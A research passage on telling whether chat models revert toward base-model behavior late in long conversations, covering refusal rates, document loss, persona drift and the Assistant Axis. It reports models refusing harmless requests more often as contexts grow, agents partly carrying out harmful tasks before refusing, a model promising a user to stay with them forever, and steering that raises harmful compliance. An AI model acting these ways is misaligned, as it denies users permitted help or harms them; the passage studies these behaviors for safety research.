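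A detector can also start to classify a model's text as human because the model is copying its user's style. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared how much models and people adapt to their conversation partner's style. The models adapted at least as much as people did on many features. Chat models generally adapted less than base models.

Style copying is therefore ambiguous evidence of reversion. If a user writes casual messages without capital letters and the model begins to do the same, its text may look more human although its post-training is intact. But base models copy more, so an increased tendency to copy could also be a sign of reversion. To separate the two explanations, researchers can rewrite the user's messages in several styles without changing their content. Ordinary copying would make the model's style follow the user's in each version. If the chat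 model's tendency to copy increased with context length until it matched the base model's, reversion would be a better explanation.

The user's style may also change during a recorded chat, which is another reason to test rewritten versions. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examines whether models and people each adapt to the other's style.

The other main risk is that damaged text can lower detection rates. When Anand and colleagues removed an internal direction that separates chat models from their base models, detectors flagged fewer texts, but the strongest versions of this edit worked partly by making the writing worse. A detector trained on polished assistant prose may not flag badly degraded prose.

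The table lists the changes each cause would probably produce. These are predictions, since nobody appears to have used the three measures together on long conversations.

| Cause | Share flagged as AI | Overlap density | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Falls | Rises | Usually rises |
| Copying a casual user | Falls | May rise | Unclear |
| Random errors | May fall | Falls | Rises |
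| Repeating the same phrases | Unclear | May rise | Falls |

Overlap density is most useful for recognizing random errors, because a garbled sentence is unlikely to match long passages of human writing. It is less useful for recognizing repetition, since a common phrase repeated several times may well appear somewhere in 600 billion tokens. None of the three measures clearly separates reversion from copying, so the rewritten user messages are still needed.

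### Base models also refuse

A fall in refusals is an imperfect sign of reversion. Developers use post-training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but base models refuse many of them too. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The scoring counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so it may have missed some of the base models' refusals.

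Some base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot text in their training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though the web pages used to train it date from before ChatGPT's release. Base models may also have learned to refuse from people on the internet, who often say they can't help with something.

The base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the two speakers as user and assistant. It refused 100% when an introduction described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, although many of these refusals were statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help. A long transcript of polite replies could have a similar effect, so the base model might refuse far more often after fifty turns than in a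 fresh context. A chat model could then revert completely to base-model behavior with little change in its refusal rate.

Reversion could even increase refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. If its base model refused as often as the three base models above, which would need checking, reversion would raise the chat model's refusal rate. Researchers should therefore measure both models' refusal rates before predicting the direction of the change.

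If the base and chat models refuse harmless requests equally often, as in the JailbreakBench experiment, reversion should not change that rate. A chat model that starts refusing requests for recipes and travel advice is probably drifting in some other way.

### How refusals change in long contexts

Published results from long contexts go in both directions. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools that includes harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, and harmless versions of them. The researchers lengthened the context with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, which in the main experiment consisted of random tokens placed after the task description.

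GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes the rate as half as high, which would be about 40%. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often as it approached its context limit.

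Grok's falling refusal rate may not be a safety failure, because its score on harmless tasks also fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% as its refusals increased. With 800,000 tokens of padding, it refused less often than at 200,000, although its ability had declined further. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The models also ran through commercial services, which may have added their own safety filters.

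These results support using filler controls, since random tokens alone can greatly raise or lower refusal rates. They are weak evidence about reversion because none of the tests included a base model and the contexts were not conversations.

Refusals can also rise when the questions are harmless. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, placed a long list of invented facts about star systems, guilds and creatures in the context, then asked questions that contained a false claim. A question might give the wrong width for a star and ask whether it was right. Models seldom agreed with the false claim, but they declined to answer more often as the list grew. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate was 0% with about 2,000 tokens of facts, 70.4% at 64,000 and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 15.4% to 78.8% at 512,000.

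At 64,000 tokens, Haiku declined most questions with a false premise. It could still answer nearly all of the ordinary questions about the same kinds of facts, so it had not generally lost access to the list. A refusal counter that treated "I don't have enough information" as a safety refusal would show Haiku becoming much more cautious. Eliav also asked one fixed set of questions at every context length, and Haiku declined more of them as the context grew, so the rise was not caused by harder questions at the longer lengths.

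*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found a smaller change in 20-turn dialogues with harmless requests that sound dangerous. DeepSeek-R1's rate of full compliance fell from 70% to 56%, and Qwen2-VL's fell from just under 40% to 27%. The models saw only the last few replies at each turn, so a growing context can't explain the drop. The paper's explanation is that the replies gradually diverged from the planned dialogue, so later requests fit the conversation less well. Refusals can change for another reason when the model has an assigned role, a setting in which *Persistent Personas?* tracks them.

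### Comparing refusals request by request

A better test is to check which refusals disappear. If a chat model is reverting toward its base model, the refusals it loses should mostly be for requests that the base model doesn't refuse. If its refusals are weakening for an unrelated reason, the losses should be spread more evenly across requests.

Suppose a fresh chat model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests but stops refusing 22 of those 90 after a long conversation. Given the same transcript, the base model refuses 46 of the 90. The table shows how the 22 lost refusals should be distributed if the chat model has reverted halfway to the base model, and if the losses are random.

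| | Base also refuses (46 requests) | Base does not refuse (44 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Losses if the chat model reverts halfway | 0 | 22 |
| Losses if refusals disappear at random | About 11 | About 11 |

The overall refusal rate is the same in both rows, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations. But if the base model refuses some requests that the fresh chat model accepts, reversion should cause the chat model to begin refusing a few of them, which a general weakening of refusals would not do.

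Some requests are easier to recognize as harmful than others, which is a serious confound. Both models may refuse an explicit request for a bomb recipe, while only the chat model refuses a request whose purpose is disguised. Any damage to the chat model would probably affect its refusal of the disguised request first, which would look like agreement with the base model. To control for this, researchers can compare requests that the fresh chat model refuses with equal probability but that the base model treats differently. They can also check the noisy copies of the chat model from the calibration test. If these lose the same refusals as the chat model does after a long conversation, agreement with the base model is poor evidence of reversion.

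Matching requests in this way requires estimating the probability that the model refuses each one, because a single reply shows only whether it refused once. Sampling 20 replies per request gives a rough estimate. Adding up the probabilities of common refusal openings is more precise, and can detect a fall from 99.9% to 90%, which a single reply would usually miss. But the list of openings has to cover how both models refuse, since a base model may refuse in words that a chat model never uses.

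### Wording and understanding

The wording of the remaining refusals provides more evidence. LLaMA 1 7B's refusals were often short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long, moralizing explanations. If Vicuna's refusals became blunt late in a conversation, that would suggest reversion, unless its answers to harmless questions had become equally short. The base models of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 often refused in much the same way as their chat versions, so wording would be less informative for those pairs.

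Recording the reason given for each refusal is useful. A model might say that the request is harmful, that it doesn't know how to do the task, or that it lacks information, or it might give no reason. If the base model often claims ignorance and the chat model usually cites harm, a shift from harm to ignorance fits reversion. It also fits degradation, because a model that has lost track of the task may truthfully say that it doesn't understand.

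Researchers therefore need to test whether the model understood the request. They can run each check in a separate copy of the conversation, as Ding and colleagues did with their unrelated questions. In one copy, they ask the model to say in one sentence what the user wants. In another, they replace the harmful request with a harmless one of similar difficulty, as AgentHarm does with its paired tasks.

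Replies that don't refuse need checking too. A base model may respond to a harmful request by repeating it or writing another like it, which is neither a refusal nor help. A damaged chat model may produce something useless. Scoring both as compliance would make the two models appear to behave alike. The scoring should at least separate refusals, useful answers, continuations that ignore the request, and nonsense.

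The timing of an agent's refusal also matters. Hadeliya and colleagues found that some agents refused a harmful task only after starting it and using one or more tools. For Grok 4 Fast, these delayed refusals made up a larger share of all refusals in longer contexts. A test that checks only the first reply would count these cases as compliance, and the final message alone would not show that the agent had already carried out part of the task.

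## Telling fluent base-like text from broken text

Late in a conversation about a trip to Portugal, a user asks what to pack. The chat model answers with a few lines in the style of a travel forum, then adds a second forum member who disagrees with the first. The reply could be close to what the base model would write at that point, or the chat model could have lost track of the conversation and produced something that happens to read well. Researchers can grade such text against the base model's continuations. They can also test what the chat model can still predict and do, which depends less on judgment.

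### Grading a continuation

A competent continuation should follow from the conversation and from its own earlier sentences, but a model can be coherent and still get facts wrong. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran 100-turn dialogues in which models had to track budgets or warehouse stock. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. Coherence, measured by how rarely neighboring steps of an answer contradicted each other, fell far less, since a model with the wrong stock count can still reason consistently from it. Graders should therefore also check a few facts established in the conversation, such as the user's destination.

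Repetition is easier to measure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use the score

$$r = 1 - D_2 D_3 D_4$$

where $D_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the reply that are distinct. The score is 0 if no two-word sequence recurs, and it approaches 1 in an endless loop. It also catches loops in which some of the words change. In one of their examples, Qwen3.5-9B kept repeating a 14-word sentence about whether to mention one more thing it could write, and more than 370 different concepts, including dragons and prayer, passed through the same slot. Each repetition adds 14 two-word sequences, but only the two containing the new word are new. The same goes for three of the three-word sequences and four of the four-word ones, so the score approaches $1 - (2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4)/14^3 \approx 0.99$.

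Fluent text also repeats itself more as it gets longer, so comparisons should use samples of equal length. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that repetition of four-word sequences rose with the length of models' written reasoning, and noted that some of this is unavoidable with a fixed vocabulary.

Researchers can also score each sample's likelihood under an independent model. Garbled text gets a low likelihood, while text stuck in a loop gets a very high one because each new copy is easy to predict. Good text falls in between, in a range that researchers can estimate from the paired base model's samples. The scorer should be a base model from another family. A chat model would probably favor text that sounds like an assistant. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that chat models give their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on text they wrote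 themselves, compared with well below 0.7 for base models.

A chat model that fails to stop may have become more base-like or may have broken down. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) notes that a base model has no special token for the end of its turn. In a transcript with speaker labels, it may finish the assistant's reply, write the user's label and carry on. If a chat model does the same and follows the label with a sensible user message, it has become more base-like. If it instead keeps restating its answer, breakdown is the better explanation.

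Chat models are often bad at writing user messages, so the quality of an invented one is informative. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 chat models write the user's next message and used a language model to judge whether it reacted to the conversation. Common failures included repeating the original question and continuing to speak as the assistant. After grade-school math problems, Qwen3.5-27B never wrote a genuine follow-up when it always took the most probable token, but did so 22% of the time at temperature 1. At the same temperature, gpt-oss-120b did so 0.1% of the time. The study did not test base models, but *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained to imitate users did better overall when trained from a base checkpoint rather than a chat checkpoint.

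User messages that a chat model writes in response to its own replies are fairly good evidence of reversion, provided they belong to the conversation in progress. In Eshra and colleagues' study, one Mistral model responded to a short garbled input by inventing both sides of an exchange about American history, continuing to the limit of about 20,000 tokens. Each message might have passed as a competent continuation, but the exchange was unrelated to the input.

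### Comparing samples with the base model's

Base models also produce bad text sometimes, so these grades are hard to interpret without a reference. A reasonable procedure would be to draw 20 continuations at the same temperature from each of four sources: the chat model after the real conversation, the chat model after filler, the base model after the real conversation, and a noisy copy of the chat model from the calibration test. Graders who don't know the source then sort the continuations into assistant replies, other competent continuations, and broken text.

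Suppose the base model's samples are 70% assistant replies, 15% other competent continuations and 15% broken text. A chat model with the same percentages would show no sign of degradation beyond what is normal for its base. A chat model with 70% assistant replies and 30% broken text would stop sounding like an assistant just as often, but all of its other samples would be broken. With 20 samples per source, a difference of 15 percentage points is only three samples, so researchers need to pool many conversations.

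Web-like text is weak evidence of competence by itself. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found that when extreme repetition pushed ChatGPT out of dialogue, its output was often nonsensical, and only a small fraction was copied from its pretraining data. The *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report found that its models diverged similarly about 59% of the time, but only about 0.2% of the resulting output counted as memorized. The memorized text was often boilerplate code or web content.

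### The document-loss test

The most discriminating test would measure how well the chat model predicts documents that people wrote. For a document $d$ of $T$ tokens placed after a context $c$, a model's loss is

$$L(d \mid c) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(d_t \mid c, d_{<t})$$

A lower loss means better prediction. Base models are trained to predict text, and post-training makes them worse at it. Li and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 2 and OLMo predicted text worse than their base models on all nine collections tested, even those made up of assistant conversations. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports the gap as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss. Perplexity was more than 4 higher for Llama-7B-Chat than for its base, and nearly 3 higher for a post-trained OLMo 7B.

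If a long conversation causes reversion, the chat model's loss on human documents should fall toward the base model's. If it causes degradation, the loss should rise. This is more useful than most of the signs in style and refusals, which can move in the same direction under either hypothesis. No published study appears to have run the test after long conversations, so the steps below are a proposal:

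1. Choose several hundred human-written documents that are unrelated to the conversations and that neither model saw in training. Check that the base model predicts them clearly better than the fresh chat model does.
2. Put each document after a fresh context, a filler context and the real conversation, with the same short separator each time. Use plain text for both models.
3. Score identical tokens with both models. Report the first 50 tokens separately, because they mostly reflect surprise at the change of subject.
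4. Compare the change in the chat model's loss, from filler to real conversation, with the change in the base model's.
5. Repeat the test with the logit mixtures and noisy copies from the calibration test, to check that the loss moves as expected.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B with some documents inserted. Seeing a document once lowered its loss by an average of 0.022 nats per token relative to a matched document they had left out, and about 89% of that effect survived post-training. The effect of prior exposure would therefore mostly cancel out when comparing a chat model with its base, but it could still obscure a small drift effect. Recent documents avoid this problem but are more likely to contain AI-written text, so their sources need checking.

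In this invented example, losses are in nats per token, and "gap" is the chat model's loss minus the base model's loss after the same context.

| Case | Chat after filler | Chat after conversation | Base after filler | Base after conversation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 2.70 | 2.73 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| Partial reversion | 2.70 | 2.58 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 0.30 → 0.15 |
| Chat model degrades | 2.70 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 0.30 → 0.52 |
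| Both models degrade | 2.70 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 2.65 | 0.30 → 0.30 |

In the last row, the chat model's loss and the base model's loss have both risen by 0.25 nats, so the problem is a general weakness with long contexts. The chat model's loss alone wouldn't show this, which is why the base model has to be run on the same conversation. The gap between the two losses isn't enough by itself either, because it would also shrink if only the base model got worse.

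In the second row, half of the gap has closed, but the chat model may have moved less than halfway to its base. A mixture of two models always has a loss at or below the weighted average of their losses, whether it mixes logits or probabilities, so a chat model that had moved 30% of the way to its base might close 50% of the gap. If reversion takes either form, the share of the gap that closes is an upper limit on how far the model has reverted.

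### When a lower loss does not mean reversion

Flattening can also lower the loss if the chat model starts out overconfident. Suppose people continue a certain sentence with word A 60% of the time and word B 40%. The base model predicts exactly this, and its loss is 0.67 nats. The chat model gives A 98% and B 2%, for a loss of 1.58. If damage mixes the chat model's prediction evenly with a coin flip, it gives A 74% and B 26%, and its loss falls to 0.72. Judged by loss, this looks like almost complete reversion, even though the model has learned nothing about how people write.

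To guard against this, researchers can adjust each model's temperature separately in each context, using the value that gives the lowest loss on a different set of documents. In the example, all three predictions then become 60% and 40%, and the apparent reversion disappears. On real documents, some of the gap between the fresh models should remain after the adjustment, and only that remaining gap can be used to distinguish reversion from a change in confidence.

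*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) notes that a longer context usually improves prediction, and this can happen without drift. A conversation about Portuguese history would help both models predict an article on Lisbon, so the documents being predicted should be unrelated to the conversation. Conversations with pasted documents, which already need a separate condition, are a subtler problem because they contain human prose that the models can imitate. The chat model may gain more from them than the base model because it has more room to improve.

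A conversation alone may not close the whole gap. Li and colleagues fine-tuned both chat and base models on the kinds of documents they were testing, and the chat models still predicted those documents less well than the base models did. If changing the parameters didn't restore the lost ability, a context that leaves them unchanged may not either. But the chat models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and fine-tuning improved the base models too, so the experiment doesn't rule out partial recovery.

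### The skills test

A low loss doesn't guarantee that a model can use a long context. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compared models with small differences in architecture and found that neither pretraining loss nor long-context training loss tracked their long-context abilities well. The document-loss test therefore needs to be paired with a separate test of what the models can do.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of learning from examples. In ordinary few-shot tasks, the examples show the model which of its existing abilities to use. In other tasks, the model has to adapt to information it couldn't have known, such as how a particular person tends to answer survey questions. The paper calls this in-context steerability. It compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on both kinds of task. On ordinary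 tasks, post-training significantly raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. On steerability tasks, it raised accuracy in 7 of 76 and lowered it in 35.

A skills test could include both kinds of task:

| | Ordinary few-shot tasks | Steerability tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Little change | Rises toward the base model |
| Generic degradation | Falls | Falls |

Higher scores on the steerability tasks would be especially informative, since damage rarely makes a model better at something difficult. The ordinary tasks would show whether the model still works. Both sets should be presented as plain text, without the chat template. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) presented its patterns this way and asked models to continue them, because a chat model using its template answers the last question instead of continuing the pattern.

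The main difficulty is that accuracy may differ little between the base and chat models. On one set of survey questions, Gemma's base model got 42.1% right and the chat model 40.4%. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 10,000 independent questions per condition. The gap in loss on the same answers was much larger, at 1.50 for the base model and 4.10 for the chat model, but some of it may again be due to overconfidence.

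*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found a larger difference in behavior. It trained models to favor one side of a two-sided question, then tested whether instructions could still steer them to either side. On multiple-choice questions, steering worked 88% of the time for the base model, 27% after 48 training updates and 0.9% for the final models. The training was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary chat models may well have lost less steerability. Scores for free-text answers fell only from 6.28 to 5.85, which suggests that much of the loss is specific to multiple-choice answers.

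Post-training also weakens a model's ability to sample from a stated distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated and actual probabilities. In OLMo 2, the error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. This steady rise makes the skill useful for a reversion test, because an intermediate error could be compared with the errors of the intermediate checkpoints.

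Flattening can look like recovery here too. If the target probabilities for three options are 60%, 30% and 10%, a chat model that gives 98%, 1% and 1% has an error of 0.38. Replacing half its answers with uniformly random choices reduces the error to 0.13. But the second and third options then get 17% each, when the second should be three times as likely as the third. Researchers should check these proportions as well as the total error.

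### Evidence of generic degradation

Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, tested whether unrelated conversation makes models worse at answering questions. They gave six commercial models 198 graduate-level science questions, either alone or after 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of real chats between other people and older chatbots. In the two longest contexts, average accuracy was 3.5% to 13% lower in relative terms than with no earlier conversation, depending on the model. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4% to about 45%, and nearly all of the drop came by 4,000 tokens. The smallest drop, for Claude Haiku, amounts to two or three questions and could easily be chance.

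Something other than length may also explain the drop. The earlier replies came from weaker models such as Vicuna 33B, so the tested models may have been imitating poorer answers. In another condition, the context consisted of multiple-choice questions from other fields, and the instructions appeared only at the start. Gemini Flash's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 12.8% at 64,000 tokens, but recovered to 43.8% when Hankache and colleagues repeated the instructions before the final question. The large drops in this setup came mainly from wrongly formatted answers. A skills test should therefore give its instructions next to each question and count formatting errors separately.

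Studies of ordinary multi-turn use often can't separate the effect of a longer context from that of harder questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 after the first turn, but the follow-up questions may have been harder to answer well. Şenol's dialogues hold difficulty fixed, and accuracy still fell sharply. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state kept accuracy 0.52 to 0.59 higher, so the models could do each step. But the summary also shortened the context and removed the models' earlier mistakes, and the result doesn't show which of these changes mattered. The three models tested, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, are also well behind current ones.

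Newer models still degrade on some tasks. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) tested 30 models with inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall changed little with length, but performance dropped by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens on tasks that involved tracking a changing state or learning a pattern from many observations. At 512,000 tokens, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than simple baselines on tasks such as following balls under swapped cups. By contrast, *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over graphs, found no significant change between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a decline that may be real but that the test was too small to confirm.

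Eshra and colleagues found that current models can break down completely into endless loops, but the triggers were short garbled inputs rather than long chats. With one set of inputs, Phi-4-reasoning fell into extreme repetition every time, Olmo 3 7B Instruct about 2% of the time, and Qwen3-14B about 0.6% of the time. These results are useful for testing a repetition measure, but they are weak evidence of how often long conversations cause loops.

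*LEAPS* is the only one of these studies that included base models. The post-trained versions of Gemma 4 and Kimi Linear did slightly worse than their base models on shorter inputs, but about equally well at 128,000 tokens. This convergence doesn't establish reversion, because performance on these tasks was generally falling, and two models that are both failing will also end up with similar scores. A skills test can support reversion only if the base model still does well in the long context and the chat model improves toward it.

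## Checking for a return to the default persona or a shift to another character

A chat model can change a great deal over a long conversation, while staying fluent and competent, without moving closer to its base model. For example, a model playing a vampire may slip back into the ordinary Assistant, or a model with no assigned role may become another character, such as a devoted companion. Someone reading only the replies could mistake either change for a return to the base model, so a test also needs the chat model's own default behavior as a reference. Measurements of the model's internal activity can also help.

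### When an assigned role fades

*Persistent Personas?* tested seven chat models (two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash) in dialogues of just over 100 rounds. A system prompt assigned the model one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat or the computer HAL 9000. A baseline version of each model had no role.

Half of the dialogues were interviews with the character, and in the other half users asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut every dialogue at ten points, including the start, and asked the same test questions after each cut. The questions included personality interviews, general instructions, instructions with checkable constraints, and 450 requests that were harmful or only sounded harmful (such as how to kill a Python script). Another language model scored most of the answers.

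As the conversations went on, the models' measured personalities became less like their assigned characters' and more like the baseline's, and their answers about the characters' lives and expertise got worse. Replies became less in character from about round 7 in the help dialogues, but the decline was clear only in the last rounds of the interviews. Larger models stayed in character better but still drifted.

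Role-playing models refused more harmful requests as the conversations went on. At first they complied more often than the baseline did, but by the late rounds they refused at least as often. In a fresh context, Gemma 3 27B answered in Lestat's voice when asked about hurting someone, but after 102 rounds it refused. Losing the effects of post-training would more likely have reduced refusals, although base models also refuse some harmful requests.

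The researchers also looked for word patterns that distinguished role-playing replies from baseline replies in a fresh context. When Gemini played the boastful hunter Gaston, "Magnificent" was typical of the role and "As an AI" was typical of the baseline. As the dialogues went on, the role patterns became rarer and the baseline patterns became more common. When the researchers searched again at the end of the dialogues, they found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns.

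Patterns from fresh baseline replies became more common, which is the best evidence that the Assistant was coming back. Similarity to the baseline at the same round is weaker evidence, because the baseline also changed, and two models can become more alike by drifting toward a third kind of behavior. Late in the help dialogues, the baseline's answers to general instructions got worse, and the two versions performed more alike on the checkable constraints because the baseline had declined.

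In the interviews, role-playing models refused harmless requests increasingly often, and more often than the baseline, which does not fit a simple return to the default. After 102 rounds as the witch Mary Sibley, Gemma refused to explain how to stage a massacre for a TV show. Some refusals were in character, as when Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, declined to give out Minnie Mouse's home address. The role and the Assistant's caution may therefore have combined instead of one replacing the other.

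*Persistent Personas?* suggests that the growing dialogue dilutes the role description, so the model's "strong pretrained priors" outweigh it. "Pretrained" is probably the wrong word, since the habits of refusing and writing "As an AI" come largely from post-training. But the study did not include base models, so its results can't rule out that some of the change was toward them.

### Separating the default from the base model

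Assigned roles make a good test because the two hypotheses predict different answers. Suppose a model has played a vampire for 100 rounds without breaking character, and the user then asks what it had for breakfast. A base model would probably continue as the vampire, since it has 100 examples to follow. A chat model that has returned to its default would answer that it is an AI and doesn't eat.

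This works only if every reply in the transcript stays in character. If a few replies drop the role, the base model may copy those instead. Researchers can avoid this by having the chat model write each reply in a fresh context that includes the role description, as for the clean transcripts described earlier.

Researchers can measure how far the chat model's long-context predictions are from those of the same model in a fresh context with no system prompt, and from those of the base model given the same transcript. Repeating the whole test without a role is also worthwhile, since a return to the default persona cannot explain any drift in that case.

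### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* studied models that drifted away from their default persona. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers, and projecting the activations onto it gives a score for how strongly the pattern is present.

To find the direction, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role, and another model filtered out replies that did not fit the role. Averaging the activations over the remaining replies gave one vector $r_i$ for each role. The same calculation on the model's default replies gave a vector $m$. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average role:

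$$a = m - \frac{1}{R} \sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i$$

Here $R$ is the number of roles the model fully played. A high score on the axis means the model's activations resemble those of its default replies. The roles varied most along a similar direction, with evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other.

Three other language models then acted as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four topics. During help with coding and writing, the scores stayed within the Assistant's usual range. They fell much further in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. In one case study, a user told Qwen they would never talk to anyone else again, and Qwen promised to stay with them forever.

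A low score at turn 15 may mostly reflect what the user has just written rather than the length of the conversation. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the score of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the score changed from one reply to the next. Earlier turns could still matter, because they influence what the user writes. Asking the same neutral question at several points in the conversation would help separate the effect of the latest message from that of conversation length.

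The researchers also steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to their activations as they generated text. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named Alibaba, but after steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

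Steering toward the Assistant made models less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with a harmful role. A gentler version, activation capping, raises the score to a set floor whenever it falls below it. Activation capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, math, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

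The axis influences behavior, but a low score does not identify the new character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied with harmful requests more often. Comparing the activations with the role vectors would give a better idea of which character the model has taken on. A normal score does not guarantee normal behavior either, since Ding and colleagues found that steering Qwen 3 32B back toward the Assistant end of the axis did not restore its usual manner.

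The axis can also show a model moving out of a role. In another case study, Qwen played a broker of inside information and started with low scores. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the scores returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the samples.

### Why a low score does not show reversion

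The axis is calculated by comparing a chat model's default persona with the same model's other roles. The calculation doesn't use the base model, so the non-Assistant end of the axis can't be assumed to represent it.

The base model has a very similar axis. The researchers ran role-play replies from the chat version of Gemma through its base model and repeated the calculation. Each role's vector was almost identical in the two models, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Some of that agreement may come from a large component that all the role vectors share, so the main directions of variation, which the researchers computed after subtracting the average role vector, are a better guide. The top three had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83.

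*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found something similar for individual traits. Directions for these traits appeared very early in pretraining, and directions from a base checkpoint could still steer models post-trained from it, as the persona selection model predicts.

The score therefore depends heavily on the text the network is processing. A base model reading a polite, competent reply may well score near the Assistant end, and a chat model reading a ghost's monologue may score near the opposite end. If a chat model becomes a devoted companion, its score falls whether or not the base model would have predicted a companion. And if the transcript is good enough for the base model to continue as the Assistant, a chat model could revert completely to the base model's distribution with little change in its score.

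### The direction between the two models

A more suitable direction would come from comparing the chat model with its base. Anand and colleagues computed one in their study of AI-like writing. They gave both models the same 25 openings from human-written texts, let each write a continuation, and averaged the activations over the tokens it wrote. If $\mu_{\text{chat}}$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the averages at one layer, the chat-minus-base direction is

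$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{chat}} - \mu_{\text{base}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{chat}} - \mu_{\text{base}} \rVert}$$

The division gives the direction $d$ a length of 1. To test whether the direction mattered, they removed it from the chat model's activations $h$ while the model wrote, replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$. They picked the layer where the removal most reduced the share of texts that the detector Pangram flagged as AI-written, then tested on 500 new openings.

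| Chat model | Fall in share flagged by Pangram (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.0 |
| Five Qwen2.5 models, 1.5B to 32B | 74.9 to 95.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.8 |

Removing random directions from four of the models lowered the share by at most 1.6 points, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the effect. But the edited models still differed from base models. A language model judged their texts more relevant than the base model's in about 95% of comparisons. Removing the direction undoes part of what post-training changed, mostly in style, and leaves much of the rest in place.

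The small effect in Olmo 3 7B is a practical problem because this pair is otherwise one of the best for a reversion test. Post-training may have changed Olmo in a way that no single direction can capture. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It examined the difference between base and chat models in three pairs, and most of its tests found no clearer trace of chat training than in a baseline. However, it had to use a substitute for the real training data, which may have hidden some traces.

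### Using the same text for both models

The direction needs one change for a reversion test because it mixes differences between the networks with differences between the texts. Anand and colleagues matched the openings but took each model's activations from its own continuation. The two kinds of model also had different prompt formats, as noted earlier.

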